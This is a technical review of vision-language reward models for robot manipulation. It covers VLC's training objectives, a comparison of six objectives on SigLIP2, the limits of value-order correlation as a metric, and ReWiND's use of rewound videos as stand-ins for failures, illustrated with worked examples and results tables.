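VLC builds on CLIP4Clip, which adapts CLIP to video search. It takes 12 frames from across the video and embeds the frames and the caption with CLIP's two encoders. A transformer, a type of network that can relate every item in a sequence to every other, then processes the frame embeddings in order. Unlike S3D, which averages over the clip, a transformer can learn to give the last few frames more weight.

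Alakuijala and colleagues tried two ways of using the caption. In the first, the transformer reads only the frames and condenses them into one video embedding, and the score is the cosine similarity between that embedding and the caption's. In the second, the transformer takes the caption's embedding along with the frames, and the network outputs the score directly. They chose the second because it was more accurate in their tests.

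This is probably because a summary made without the caption has to keep everything any caption might mention. For a table with several objects, it would have to record which one the gripper touched and that object's colour, shape and relative size. If the transformer also receives "Grasp the cyan object", it can concentrate on colour.

Without cosine similarity, the scores no longer have a fixed range from −1 to 1. The first image of one attempt may also score higher than the first image of another attempt at the same task. When Alakuijala and colleagues trained policies, they therefore subtracted each attempt's first score from all of its scores, so that every attempt started at zero, and then rescaled the results.

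### The full objective

A training batch has $N$ successful videos $v^1,\ldots,v^N$ with captions $c^1,\ldots,c^N$, and $M$ failed attempts $v^{N+1},\ldots,v^{N+M}$. Let $S(v,c)$ be the score for a whole video and $S(v_{1:t},c)$ the score for its first $t$ frames. For successful video $i$, leaving out constants used for averaging, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{e^{S(v^i,c^i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{S(v^i,c^j)}}-\log\frac{e^{S(v^i,c^i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N+M}e^{S(v^j,c^i)}}$$

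This has the same form as CLIP's loss, except that the second fraction also includes the failed attempts. They serve only as negatives, meaning wrong answers that the model should score below the right one.

The ranking loss adds up every fall in the score over the 12 frames of a successful video, and the complete objective gives it a weight of 33:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{t=2}^{12}\max\!\big(0,\;S(v^i_{1:t-1},c^i)-S(v^i_{1:t},c^i)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+33\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

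If four successive scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8, the fall from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 0.2 to the ranking loss. The rises add nothing, whatever their size.

Failed attempts are useful because they usually show the same objects as the successes. Suppose a successful video scores 3 for its caption, a failed attempt at the same task scores 2.5, and ten videos of other tasks score −2 each. In the second fraction, the failed attempt has 36% of the total weight and the other ten videos have 4% between them. About nine tenths of the downward push on the wrong videos' scores therefore goes to the failed attempt, and recognising the objects does not help the model lower that attempt's score.

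### Nineteen scenes without the object shortcut

Alakuijala and colleagues developed VLC on VLMBench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, to avoid tuning it to Meta-World, where they planned to train policies. They collected 2,700 successful demonstrations and 1,600 failures of a picking task. The instructions identified an object by its shape, its colour, or a comparison with other objects, such as the larger one or the one in front.

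The usual measures of a video-text model were poor predictors of whether VLC could track progress on the task. These included test loss, how often the model retrieved the right video for a caption, and how well its scores separated matching pairs from mismatched ones. The main problem was that a model can match many captions to videos just by detecting the named objects, without using the order of events or whether the robot succeeded. This shortcut, which *Test of Time* and *Paxion* found in general video models, can also inflate the test results of a model trained on robot videos.

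The researchers therefore built 19 test scenes. All the videos in a scene start from the same arrangement of objects, but the robot reaches for a different object in each one. Only one video shows the robot following the instruction, and the model passes the scene if it scores that video highest. Because all the videos show the same objects, detecting a cyan object somewhere in the picture doesn't help.

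The table gives the share of scenes passed without the ranking loss. "Altered images" means random changes to the appearance of the training images, and "random frames" means taking one random frame from each of 12 equal stretches of the video instead of evenly spaced frames.

| Training set-up | Caption compared by cosine similarity | Caption read with the frames |
|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 51.6% | 52.6% |
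| Altered images | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Random frames | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Both | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Both, with failures not limited to negatives | 72.6% | 76.8% |

Processing the caption and frames together made almost no difference in the simplest set-up but added 20 points when the training data were more varied. Using failures only as negatives helped this joint version slightly but hurt the cosine version.

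The researchers then added the ranking loss to the best set-up in the table. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.1% with a weight of 3.3, 83.2% with 10, and 88.4% with 33, then fell to 85.3% with 100. With only 19 scenes, the rise from 80.0% to 88.4% amounts to fewer than two extra scenes on average. All four weights did better than zero, which is some evidence that the ranking loss helps, but 33 beat 10 and 100 by only about one scene or less. The 88.4% is also probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the weight using these same scenes.

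The scenes rule out one shortcut, but they do not test timing. The failures they show are grasps at the wrong object, which a model can detect well before the video ends. No comparison requires the model to distinguish a gripper that has closed on the right object from one that is about to.

### Learning tasks that the reward model had seen

For the first policy experiments, Alakuijala and colleagues trained VLC on videos of all 50 Meta-World tasks. They used its scores to train policies on 25 of the tasks, with five runs per task. The policies reached high success rates with less practice than policies that had only a sparse reward. The gains were largest on the harder tasks. Policies learn some easy tasks, such as pressing a handle, in so few attempts even with a sparse reward that a better reward can hardly speed up learning.

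VLC was trained on recordings of each task, but a policy in training gets into many situations that no recording shows. In Huang and colleagues' games, reward models with good test results failed in such situations. VLC's scores remained useful in situations the recordings didn't show, at least when combined with a signal for success.

A second version of VLC learned from 698,000 captioned episodes in Open X-Embodiment, recorded with real robots in many laboratories. Only 0.33% of these episodes show the type of arm that Meta-World simulates. Training this version took nearly 11 days on one Nvidia A100, compared with two hours for the Meta-World version.

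Scores from this version of VLC cut the practice needed by a factor of 2.1 on average, counting only the tasks that policies could learn both with and without them. On three tasks (pulling a handle from the side, reaching past a wall and sliding a plate), the factor was six or seven. But the average success rate across all 25 tasks rose by only five percentage points, and Alakuijala and colleagues say that VLC's scores were inaccurate on a few of them. These results suggest that VLC learned something about manipulation that carries over from real laboratories to a simulator, but they do not show that it is dependable on any given task.

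### Six tasks that it had not seen

For the hardest test, Alakuijala and colleagues held out every fifth Meta-World task in alphabetical order and trained VLC on the remaining 40, using about 1,600 successful and 1,300 failed videos. Policies could not learn four of the ten held-out tasks even with Meta-World's hand-written rewards, so the main comparison used the other six.

They compared VLC with five earlier models, each trained further on the same 40 tasks: R3M, LIV, RoboCLIP, LOReL and Voltron (from *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics*). R3M, LIV and RoboCLIP were also trained on the failed videos as extra negatives. Every policy received the sparse reward, and the table shows the effect of adding a learned reward.

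| Learned reward added to the sparse reward | Two easier tasks | Four harder tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| R3M | 2% | 24% | 16% |
| Voltron | 18% | 35% | 29% |
| LIV | 30% | 63% | 39% as printed, 52% from the rows |
| RoboCLIP | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| LOReL | 57% | 60% | 59% |
| VLC | 58% | 79% | 72% |

The researchers measured these success rates after the amount of practice that a policy trained with the hand-written reward needed to reach at least 98% success on the same task. A policy with 41% at that point might still learn the task later. This probably also explains why VLC did worse on the easier tasks than on the harder ones, since policies learn easy tasks quickly from the hand-written rewards, which leaves the other policies less time to practice.

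The preprint's table gives LIV an average of 39%, but two tasks at 30% and four harder tasks at 63% average 52%. The other averages in the table match their rows to within rounding. If 39% is correct, the figure for the harder tasks should be about 43%. LIV's reward helped by about 11 points if the average is 52%, but made almost no difference if it is 39%.

The preprint is also inconsistent about the size of VLC's advantage. VLC is 31 points above the sparse reward in the table but 34 in the text. The reported saving in practice is more than fivefold in the results section, but the gain in the conclusion is 300%, which would be fourfold.

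R3M's result is the most striking because its policies had the same success signal as those with no learned reward and still did much worse, so R3M's score must have interfered with learning. Unfamiliarity with the simulator is a poor explanation, because R3M had trained on 40 of the simulator's tasks. Further training had also made R3M's predictor much better at planning in the *LIV* experiments, but the planner there only had to choose among action sequences by their last image. Here, the policy had thousands of attempts to find states that the score overrates. Alakuijala and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

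The comparison with LOReL is the most informative about VLC's training objective. The researchers trained LOReL's yes-or-no objective with VLC's architecture and training set-up instead of LOReL's original small network, so the two models differ mainly in the objective and in how many frames they see, two for LOReL and 12 for VLC. VLC did 13 points better, with almost all of the advantage on the harder tasks. But the reported uncertainties are large, at 9 points for LOReL and 11 for VLC, even with ten runs each. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the ranking loss from that of the extra frames.

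In another test on held-out tasks, VLC had to pick out the correct execution of a movement from six candidates, five of which aimed for random positions. VLC chose correctly 80% of the time, RoboCLIP 46% and LOReL 36%, compared with about 17% for guessing. VLC's accuracy ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. A random position will usually be well away from the right one, so most of the wrong candidates were probably easier to reject than a near miss.

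### What the success signal contributed

VLC did not have to find the moment of success in any of the policy experiments. The simulator reported it, and the reward at each step was

$$r_t=\tilde S_t+50\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{success at step }t\}$$

where $\tilde S_t$ is VLC's score after the shift and rescaling. Alakuijala and colleagues chose the large weight so that the sparse reward would override VLC's estimates once the robot had earned it. Three other pairs of weights also worked quite well, and in all of them the success signal weighed at least 100 times as much as VLC's score.

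The effect is easy to see in the lid example. With scores of 0.9 per step for hovering, 1.0 for a resting lid and 0.3 for a dropped one, lowering the lid paid off only if it worked more than six times in seven. Now suppose the robot also gets 50 at every step while the lid is resting on the pot. Lowering it is worth the risk once the chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$51p+0.3\,(1-p)>0.9$$

which is true for any $p$ above about 1.2%. The score can be badly wrong about hovering and the policy will still learn to finish, as long as it succeeds now and then during practice.

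VLC therefore had to bring the robot close enough to success for that to happen, much as R3M's score did in LAMP's pretraining. The 72% is good evidence that VLC can do this on unfamiliar tasks, but it does not show how well a robot would learn in a real kitchen, where no simulator reports that the lid is on.

Plots of VLC's scores during individual attempts give a rough idea of what would happen there. In a failed attempt at opening a tap, the score reached at most 75% of its final value in a successful attempt. Suppose the hovering lid scored 0.75, with 1.0 for success and 0.3 for a dropped lid as before. Without the extra 50, lowering the lid would score higher on average than hovering only if it worked at least 64% of the time. That threshold is lower than six times in seven but still high for a policy that is just starting to learn.

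### Why the ranking loss leaves the timing open

The ranking loss is zero whenever the score never falls. This is a weak requirement, as a few invented curves for the successful lid video show:

| Shape of the curve | Frames 1 to 8 | Frame 9 (lid just above) | Frame 10 (lid resting) | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.1 rising to 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Jump at success | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
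| Jump one frame early | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| No change | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Dip before success | 0.1 rising to 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The loss penalizes neither the curve that jumps at frame 10, which has perfect timing, nor the curve that jumps at frame 9, which gives full reward to a hovering lid. It penalizes only the last curve, even though that curve separates the hovering lid from the resting one by 0.3, three times as much as the straight line does.

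The same holds for longer videos. Take any scores that never fall, so that $s_{t-1}\le s_t$ throughout, and any function $f$ that never decreases. Then

$$f(s_{t-1})\le f(s_t)$$

for every $t$, and the transformed scores also have a ranking loss of zero. If $f$ is 0 below some threshold and 1 above it, it turns the straight line into a sudden jump, and moving the threshold puts the jump at any frame. The ranking loss therefore contains no information about when the score should rise.

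This is still an improvement on R3M's language loss, which is lower for evenly spaced scores than for scores that cover the same range but jump at success. VLC's ranking loss does not discourage the jump, but it does penalise some correct scores. If the robot drops the lid halfway through an attempt, picks it up again and succeeds, an accurate score should fall when the lid drops, and the loss penalises that fall.

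The shape of the curve then depends on the rest of the training, especially on the failed attempts. The contrastive loss compares whole videos, so it lowers the score of whatever a failed attempt looks like at its end. If some failures end with the lid held just above the pot, the loss pushes VLC toward a low score for that situation. The first nine frames of a success look almost the same as such a failure, so their score should drop too, which leaves a jump at frame 10. If the robot never grasps the lid in any failure, nothing in the objective lowers the score at frame 9.

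VLC samples 12 frames per video, one from each of 12 equal stretches, which makes the exact moment of success harder to learn. In a 120-frame video, each stretch is ten frames long. If the lid comes to rest at frame 115, frames 114 and 115 are in the same stretch, so the training sample never includes both. The ranking loss therefore couldn't compare them directly, even if it required more than a score that doesn't fall.

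*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes VLC's objective as a relative target and argues that training is more stable with a fixed target for each frame. It also notes that failed attempts are burdensome to collect and missing from most existing datasets. Fixed targets would determine the shape of the curve, because only one set of scores would minimize the loss. But if the target is the share of the video elapsed, the hovering lid at frame 9 has a target of 0.9, and a model that learns the targets perfectly will reproduce the straight line. Like Alakuijala and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues relied on a separate success signal when they trained policies.

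## Six training objectives compared on one model and one dataset

VLC beat R3M and LIV on unfamiliar tasks, but it's unclear how much the training objective contributed because the three models also differ in architecture, number of input frames and earlier training data. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the objective's effect in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*. They trained the same image-text model six times on the same recordings, with a different objective each time. A plain triplet loss, included as a simple baseline, got the best average results.

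### The shared set-up

The model was SigLIP2, which scores single frames against an instruction, as CLIP does. To limit overfitting, Roy and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The training data came from 44 Meta-World tasks, with three expert demonstrations per task (132 in all) and three camera views of each. Roy and colleagues took up to 50,000 samples from this data, randomly varying the camera view across time steps. They held out three tasks for testing (pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door) and removed the other versions of the button task from the training data.

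The first test measured how often the model could pick which of two frames had the higher reward under Meta-World's hand-written reward function. It used 10,000 pairs per held-out task, drawn from random and imperfect attempts, and guessing would score 50%. The second test measured value-order correlation on 50 expert attempts per task. Neither test involved training a policy.

### Ranking later frames above earlier ones

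Write $z_t$ for the embedding of frame $t$, $u$ for the embedding of the instruction and $S$ for their similarity, with frame $i$ earlier than frame $j$ in the same video. The time-contrastive loss, adapted to text, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TCN-text}}=-\log\frac{e^{S(z_j,u)}}{e^{S(z_j,u)}+e^{S(z_i,u)}+e^{S(z',u)}}$$

where $z'$ comes from a different video. This loss pulls the later frame towards the instruction and pushes the earlier frame and the other video's frame away from it. It assumes that the later of any two frames in a demonstration matches the instruction better. It has the same form as R3M's language loss, which favours even steps over a jump at the end.

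The second objective imitates R3M by adding the time-contrastive loss on images alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R3M}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{TCN}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{TCN-text}}$$

As in R3M's own training, the image term pulls together the embeddings of frames that are close in time, as if they showed much the same thing, even when the lid is hovering in one and resting in the other.

*Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017), the original version, did almost the reverse. It mainly used videos from two cameras filming at once, and its loss pulled together two views of the same moment and pushed away a similar-looking frame from a neighbouring moment. This loss would suit the lid problem better, because the encoder has to find what changed between the two moments. Roy and colleagues also had synchronised cameras, but they tested the single-video form that R3M uses.

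The triplet loss comes from face recognition. *FaceNet* (2015) trained a network to place a photo of a person closer to other photos of the same person than to photos of anyone else, by at least a fixed margin. In Roy and colleagues' version, the instruction takes the place of the first photo, the later frame is the match and the earlier frame is the mismatch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\;S(z_i,u)-S(z_j,u)+\alpha\big),\qquad \alpha=0.3$$

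The loss is zero once the later frame scores at least 0.3 above the earlier one. Unlike the time-contrastive loss, it has no term for other videos, so matching the instruction to the right scene depends on what SigLIP2 already learned.

The margin also affects the shape of the curve. VLC's ranking loss is zero for any curve that never falls, but the triplet loss penalises flat stretches. Ten frames make 45 pairs. If the score stays at 0 until the lid comes to rest at frame 10, 36 of those pairs have equal scores, and each has a loss of 0.3. The average loss is then 0.24, however large the jump. A straight line that rises by 0.6 over the whole video has an average loss of 0.10. So the triplet loss favours gradual improvement over a signal that appears only at the moment of success.

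It also cannot be fully satisfied, at least if the similarity is a cosine, because nine steps of 0.3 would need a range of 2.7 and cosine similarity has a range of only 2, from −1 to 1.

### VIP's countdown to the goal

VIP starts from reinforcement learning. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) imagined a person in a video receiving a reward of −1 at every frame until reaching the goal, which is the video's last frame. The value of a frame is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. For a frame $n$ steps from the goal, this is

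$$V=-(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})=-\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

In the lid example with $\gamma=0.9$, the value is a countdown that rises from about −6.1 at frame 1 to −1.9 at frame 8, −1 at frame 9 and 0 at frame 10. Rescaling the values so that frame 1 is 0 and frame 10 is 1 gives 0.84 for frame 9, where the lid is hovering. This is slightly below the 0.89 that a straight line would give.

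VIP has no separate network for the value. It uses the similarity between a frame and the goal instead. In the version adapted to text, the instruction takes the place of the goal image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP-text}}=-(1-\gamma)\,\overline{S(z_i,u)}+\log\overline{\exp\!\big(S(z_j,u)+1-\gamma\,S(z_{j+1},u)\big)}$$

The bars denote averages over the batch. The first term pulls an early frame towards the instruction. The second pushes frame $j$ away from it and pulls the next frame closer. The exponential gives the most weight to the steps where the score improves least.

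VIP pulls the beginning of a video towards its goal, whereas a time-contrastive loss on images pushes distant frames apart. The pull only limits how far from the goal the beginning can end up. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues argue that it links the start and end of a task, while the second term spaces out the frames between them. They wanted distances to the goal to fall smoothly, because a robot following the reward can get stuck at any bump in the curve.

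However, VIP's objective gives a smooth countdown a lower loss than a perfectly timed success signal. In a simplified case where the first term always uses frame 1 of the lid video and the second averages over the nine pairs of neighbouring frames, the countdown has a loss of 0.61. A score that stays flat and jumps at frame 10 has a loss of at least 0.88, no matter how large the jump.

Roy and colleagues tested this text version alone and combined with VIP's original image version. In the image version, any segment of a video can serve as a complete example, with its last frame as the goal, so the hovering lid can be the goal in one sample and an intermediate step in another.

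### How LIV adds a contrastive loss

LIV extends VIP to language. Its developers first wrote down the sum of the image and text versions, then showed that the text version contains an ordinary contrastive loss as a special case. Suppose every video is just its final frame $g$, repeated. Then $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_{j+1}$ are all the same, and the text loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP-text}}=-\log\frac{e^{(1-\gamma)S(g,u)}}{\overline{e^{(1-\gamma)S(g',u)}}}+1$$

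where the bar averages over the final frames $g'$ in the batch. Apart from the constant, this is the kind of loss that trains CLIP. It pulls each final frame towards its own instruction and away from other instructions.

Because of this result, the *LIV* paper uses a shorter objective in practice, with the image version of VIP and the contrastive loss but not the text version. Roy and colleagues' LIV objective has all three:

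$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LIV}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP-text}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

So the experiment did not test the objective that produced the published LIV model. Both forms of the objective assume that the last frame shows what the instruction describes and that each frame is one step closer to that state than the frame before it.

In the LIV paper, after further training on demonstrations in the simulated kitchen, similarity to the goal rose almost linearly, whether the goal was given as an image or a sentence. The paper presents this as a success and as evidence of a consistent value function. It would also mean that the score increases about as much just before the moment of success as at any other time.

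### What the comparison found

The table shows accuracy on pairs of frames and value-order correlation, multiplied by 100. Each task's figure is the average of four results, one from each of the three cameras and one from their combined scores.

| Training objective | Accuracy on pairs | Correlation: button | Correlation: drawer | Correlation: door | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
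| None (SigLIP2 as released) | 46.9% | −40 | −24 | 9 | −18.5 |
| Time-contrastive, text | 65.9% | 89 | 81 | 11 | 60.4 |
| R3M combination | 66.4% | 85 | 85 | 14 | 61.4 |
| Triplet | 68.9% | 91 | 85 | 12 | 62.6 |
| VIP, text | 58.1% | 57 | 70 | −30 | 32.4 |
| VIP, text and image | 56.1% | 39 | 62 | −15 | 28.5 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 33 | 66 | 3 | 34.0 |

Before training, SigLIP2 had a correlation of −73 on the button task from one camera. The image matched "press the button" less and less as the robot went to press it, perhaps because the arm was covering the button. Training on only 132 demonstrations reversed this, which is encouraging for adapting such models to new robots.

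Roy and colleagues conclude that a simple triplet loss can outperform more complex objectives, and that much of the apparent progress in recent methods could come from their data and architectures. The evidence that the triplet loss is the best of the six is thin. The triplet loss leads the R3M combination by 2.5 points in accuracy and 1.3 points in correlation, but the published uncertainties on the correlations average about 9 points for both objectives. With 10,000 pairs per task, the random choice of pairs should shift a task's accuracy by only about half a point. But the accuracy figures don't show how much results vary between training runs, and a different set of three tasks could easily change the ranking. On door opening, the text version of the time-contrastive loss was slightly more accurate than the triplet loss (64.8% against 64.0%).

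The three ranking objectives beat the three based on VIP by a much larger margin. Even the closest members of the two groups differ by nearly 8 points in accuracy and 26 in correlation. This is decent evidence that comparing earlier and later frames works better than VIP's countdown when there are few demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about the objectives in general, because several features of the set-up may have hurt VIP and LIV.

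Changing cameras are one problem for VIP, which compares each frame with the next. Successive frames in a simulator are almost identical, so if they come from different cameras, the change of view will be far larger than the robot's progress. Zhou and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings group by viewpoint, and SigLIP2's may too. The ranking objectives use pairs of frames that are usually further apart in time, which makes the robot's progress easier to detect.

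VIP may also need more data. When Ma, Sodhani and colleagues trained a VIP encoder from scratch on about 20 demonstrations of each real-robot task, policies using it failed completely on all four tasks, while policies using VIP's pretrained encoder did not. SigLIP2 was already pretrained, so the cases differ, but overfitting is a plausible concern in both.

Unstable training also put LIV at a disadvantage. Roy and colleagues had to cut its learning rate to a tenth of the value they list for the other objectives, so it may have learned less. The LIV paper reports no such instability, and its planning results reverse the order of LIV and R3M. After further training, LIV beat R3M in both environments, succeeding in 20.0% of attempts in the simulated kitchen and 55.2% in Meta-World. Those experiments used far more data, including a million recorded steps from Meta-World.

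The R3M combination also differs from the original R3M. Roy and colleagues left out the first frame of the video, because R3M's separate scoring network would have added many parameters that the other objectives lack. That is fair to the other objectives, but it means R3M can no longer score a change instead of a state. They also gave the two parts of the objective equal weight. *DecisionNCE* (2024) argues that these parts may conflict and that R3M is hard to tune because it has so many weights. A version with better weights, or with the first frame, might well make up the 2.5 points.

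### Door opening and the limits of the pair test

No objective gave a useful correlation on door opening, and the correlations depended heavily on the camera view. With the time-contrastive loss on text, the correlation was −42 from one view and 43 from another.

Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that multi-step tasks need better methods. But they also describe opening a drawer as multi-step, and the ranking objectives scored above 80 on it. The training data does not explain the difference either. It included closing the same door, with an instruction that differs by one word, so a model could have learned to match a closed door with this kind of sentence, but the same is true of the drawer.

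The ranking objectives still reached 63% to 65% accuracy on pairs of frames from the door task, well above guessing. Many of these pairs probably compare very different situations, such as a gripper at the handle and a gripper waving in the air. A score can rank such pairs correctly without tracking how far the door has opened.

The pair test is also unlikely to be a good measure of whether a model recognizes the moment of success. Random attempts rarely succeed, so few of the 10,000 pairs can include both a finished task and a near miss. High average accuracy can also hide failures at particular moments. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained a reward model on true rewards from a simulator, and the model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7. But it could not determine the exact frame at which an object slipped from the gripper, because the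 images before and after look alike while their rewards are very different. The same problem arises when a lid touches down on a pot.

### What value-order correlation measures

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced value-order correlation as a more formal way to evaluate reward models. Researchers had been checking by eye whether a few reward curves rose smoothly. Training a policy for every task would be a more direct test, but it is impractical across hundreds of tasks and robots. The new measure needs only videos of competent attempts, because it checks the model's scores against the order of the frames. It ignores the size of the scores, so it can compare models with different scales.

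The measure assumes that an expert makes steady progress, so the true value at frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames is $t/T$. This is a reasonable rough description of a good demonstration, but it also means that the last frame before success should be worth almost as much as success itself.

The table applies the measure to five invented curves for the successful lid video. Frames with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

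| Score over the ten frames | Value-order correlation |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 0.1 to 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Slow rise to 0.45 at frame 9, then 1.0 at frame 10 | 1.00 |
| 0, then 1 from frame 6 | 0.87 |
| 0, then 1 from frame 9 (lid hovering) | 0.70 |
| 0, then 1 at frame 10 (lid resting) | 0.52 |

The bottom row has perfect timing and the lowest correlation. To check the figure, give the first nine frames their average rank of 5 and the last frame a rank of 10. The correlation between these ranks and the frame numbers is $\sqrt{22.5/82.5}$, or 0.52. For a video of $T$ frames in which only the last shows success, it is

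$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{T+1}}$$

With 100 frames, a perfect success signal scores only 0.17. Filming the same attempt at a higher frame rate makes the signal look worse.

More troublingly, the correlation is higher in the two rows above it. It rises from 0.52 to 0.70 when the hovering lid gets full reward, and to 0.87 when full reward starts at frame 6, with the lid still on its way to the pot. Among signals that switch on once, those that switch on too early have a higher correlation, and it keeps rising as the switch moves back to the middle of the video.

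A reward with a high correlation can still be good. The second row would make a good dense reward, since it guides the robot towards the pot and keeps more than half of the range for success. But it has the same rank correlation as the straight line. Some researchers use Pearson correlation instead, which depends on the scores themselves and not just their ranks. With Pearson, the straight line still gets 1.00, and the better reward drops to 0.87.

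### Evidence from models and control signals

Ma, Hejna and colleagues knew that a rising curve could be uninformative. When they showed a general vision-language model a video's frames in order and asked how complete the task was, its values tended to rise steadily regardless of the quality of the attempt. Such a model would have an excellent value-order correlation on expert videos.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 include as a control a straight line that rises steadily over time. In *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which covers 35 simulated and real tasks, the line has a perfect value-order correlation of 100, but its accuracy at scoring successful attempts above unsuccessful ones is 51%, about the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues also play each successful video forwards and then backwards. They measure the correlation with rising progress in the first half and with falling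 progress in the second, then average the two. The straight line scores zero on this test because it keeps rising in the second half, when progress is falling.

That test would not reveal much about the six models from Roy and colleagues' experiment, which score one image at a time. A single-image model gives each frame the same score in either direction, so it cannot count elapsed frames. The released LIV model works this way and scores 8.33 on both the ordinary and the forwards-and-backwards test. The high correlations of the triplet and R3M objectives must therefore come from something visible in the images, which could be the drawer opening or just the arm moving along its usual path. Value-order correlation cannot distinguish these on expert videos, where both happen together.

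Videos that include setbacks make it easier to tell whether a model tracks the task or only elapsed time. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, labelled 1,117 videos of real robots with the state of the task at each moment, including when the robot lost something it had already achieved. They compared 27 reward models and general-purpose models with a control that used only elapsed time. The control had a Pearson correlation of 1.000, higher than any model's, but detected none of the setbacks.

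A higher correlation did not guarantee better detection among the models either. PRIMO-R1 had a correlation of 0.83 and VLAC-Cut 0.70, but VLAC-Cut was better at detecting lost progress, with an F1 score of 0.27 against 0.15. The F1 score penalizes both missed setbacks and false alarms. Liang and colleagues recommend reporting the elapsed-time control alongside such results and testing separately whether a model lowers its progress estimate after a setback.

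*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) takes a similar approach. It calculates value-order correlation only on clean successes and uses the last frame's score in a separate test of whether an attempt succeeded. In the lid example, the second test would have to include attempts that end with the lid still hovering. If every failure ends with the lid on the table, a model can pass both tests and still give frame 9 nearly full reward.

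## ReWiND and rewound videos as stand-ins for failure

A reward model trained only on successful videos has no examples of failures that should score low, such as a robot picking up the right lid and then dropping it. A policy fails constantly in early practice, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such a model may reward those failures highly. VLC adds recorded failures to the training data. ReWiND avoids the need to collect real failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards so that they look like failures.

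### Predicting progress from the frames so far

At step $t$, ReWiND's reward model takes the instruction $z$ and all the frames so far, $o_{1:t}$, and outputs a progress score $R(o_{1:t},z)$. Two frozen encoders, one for images and one for sentences, turn these inputs into embeddings, and a small transformer combines them. Only the first frame is marked with its position, because if every frame were, the network could predict progress from the frame number alone.

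For a successful video of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, which assumes that progress follows elapsed time. The model also sees videos of other tasks, $o^{\text{other}}$, with the same instruction, and their target is zero throughout:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2$$

In ReWiND's training data, a video paired with the wrong instruction has a target of zero, so even a perfect video of a drawer opening gets zero for "put the lid on the pot". These mismatched pairs made up about 20% of the training examples, and without them the model could ignore the instruction. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model reword each task's instruction five to ten times, so that "cover the pot" would work as well as the original.

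ReWiND used only about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own surroundings, but added about 350,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment.

### Rewinding the lid video

Rewinding takes three steps:

1. Pick a random frame $i$ of a successful video and discard everything after it.
2. Append the $k$ frames before $i$ in reverse order, with $k$ also random.
3. Give each appended frame the same target it had in the original video.

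The loss for the new sequence is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}}=\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],z)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

Here are three ways to rewind the ten-frame lid video, supposing that the gripper closes on the lid at frame 3.

| Frames shown | Targets | What the video seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, then 3, 2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, then 0.3, 0.2 | The robot lifts the lid and puts it down again |
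| 1 to 9, then 8, 7, 6 | 0.1 rising to 0.9, then 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | The robot brings the lid to the pot and backs away |
| 1 to 10, then 9, 8, 7 | 0.1 rising to 1.0, then 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | The robot puts the lid on and takes it off again |

A score that only tracks elapsed time cannot fit these targets. In the second row, such a score, if capped at 1.0, would be 1.0 for the last three frames and add 0.29 to the loss, while a score that follows the lid's position would add nothing to it. Because 80% of the training videos are rewound, training strongly favors using the lid's position.

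The model learns from rewound videos to lower its score when the lid moves away from the pot, but the target for frame 9, where the lid is hovering, is still 0.9. Giving that frame a more useful score of 0.45 would add about 0.20 to the loss each time.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prepare the model for attempts that come close to success. In 10% of the rewound videos, they reversed only the last three frames. When the video runs to its end, as in the third row, the lid rests on the rim before it comes off, but in a near miss the lid never reaches that position.

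### Ranking failures, near-successes and successes

For the main test of reward quality, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 20 Meta-World tasks and tested it on 17 others. For each test task, they collected two failures, two near-successes and two successes from policies at various stages of training. The middle column below gives the rank correlation between score and time in successful videos, and the last column gives the rank correlation between score and degree of success across the three groups of attempts.

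| Model | Order of frames | Order of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| VLC | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| LIV, trained further on the demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
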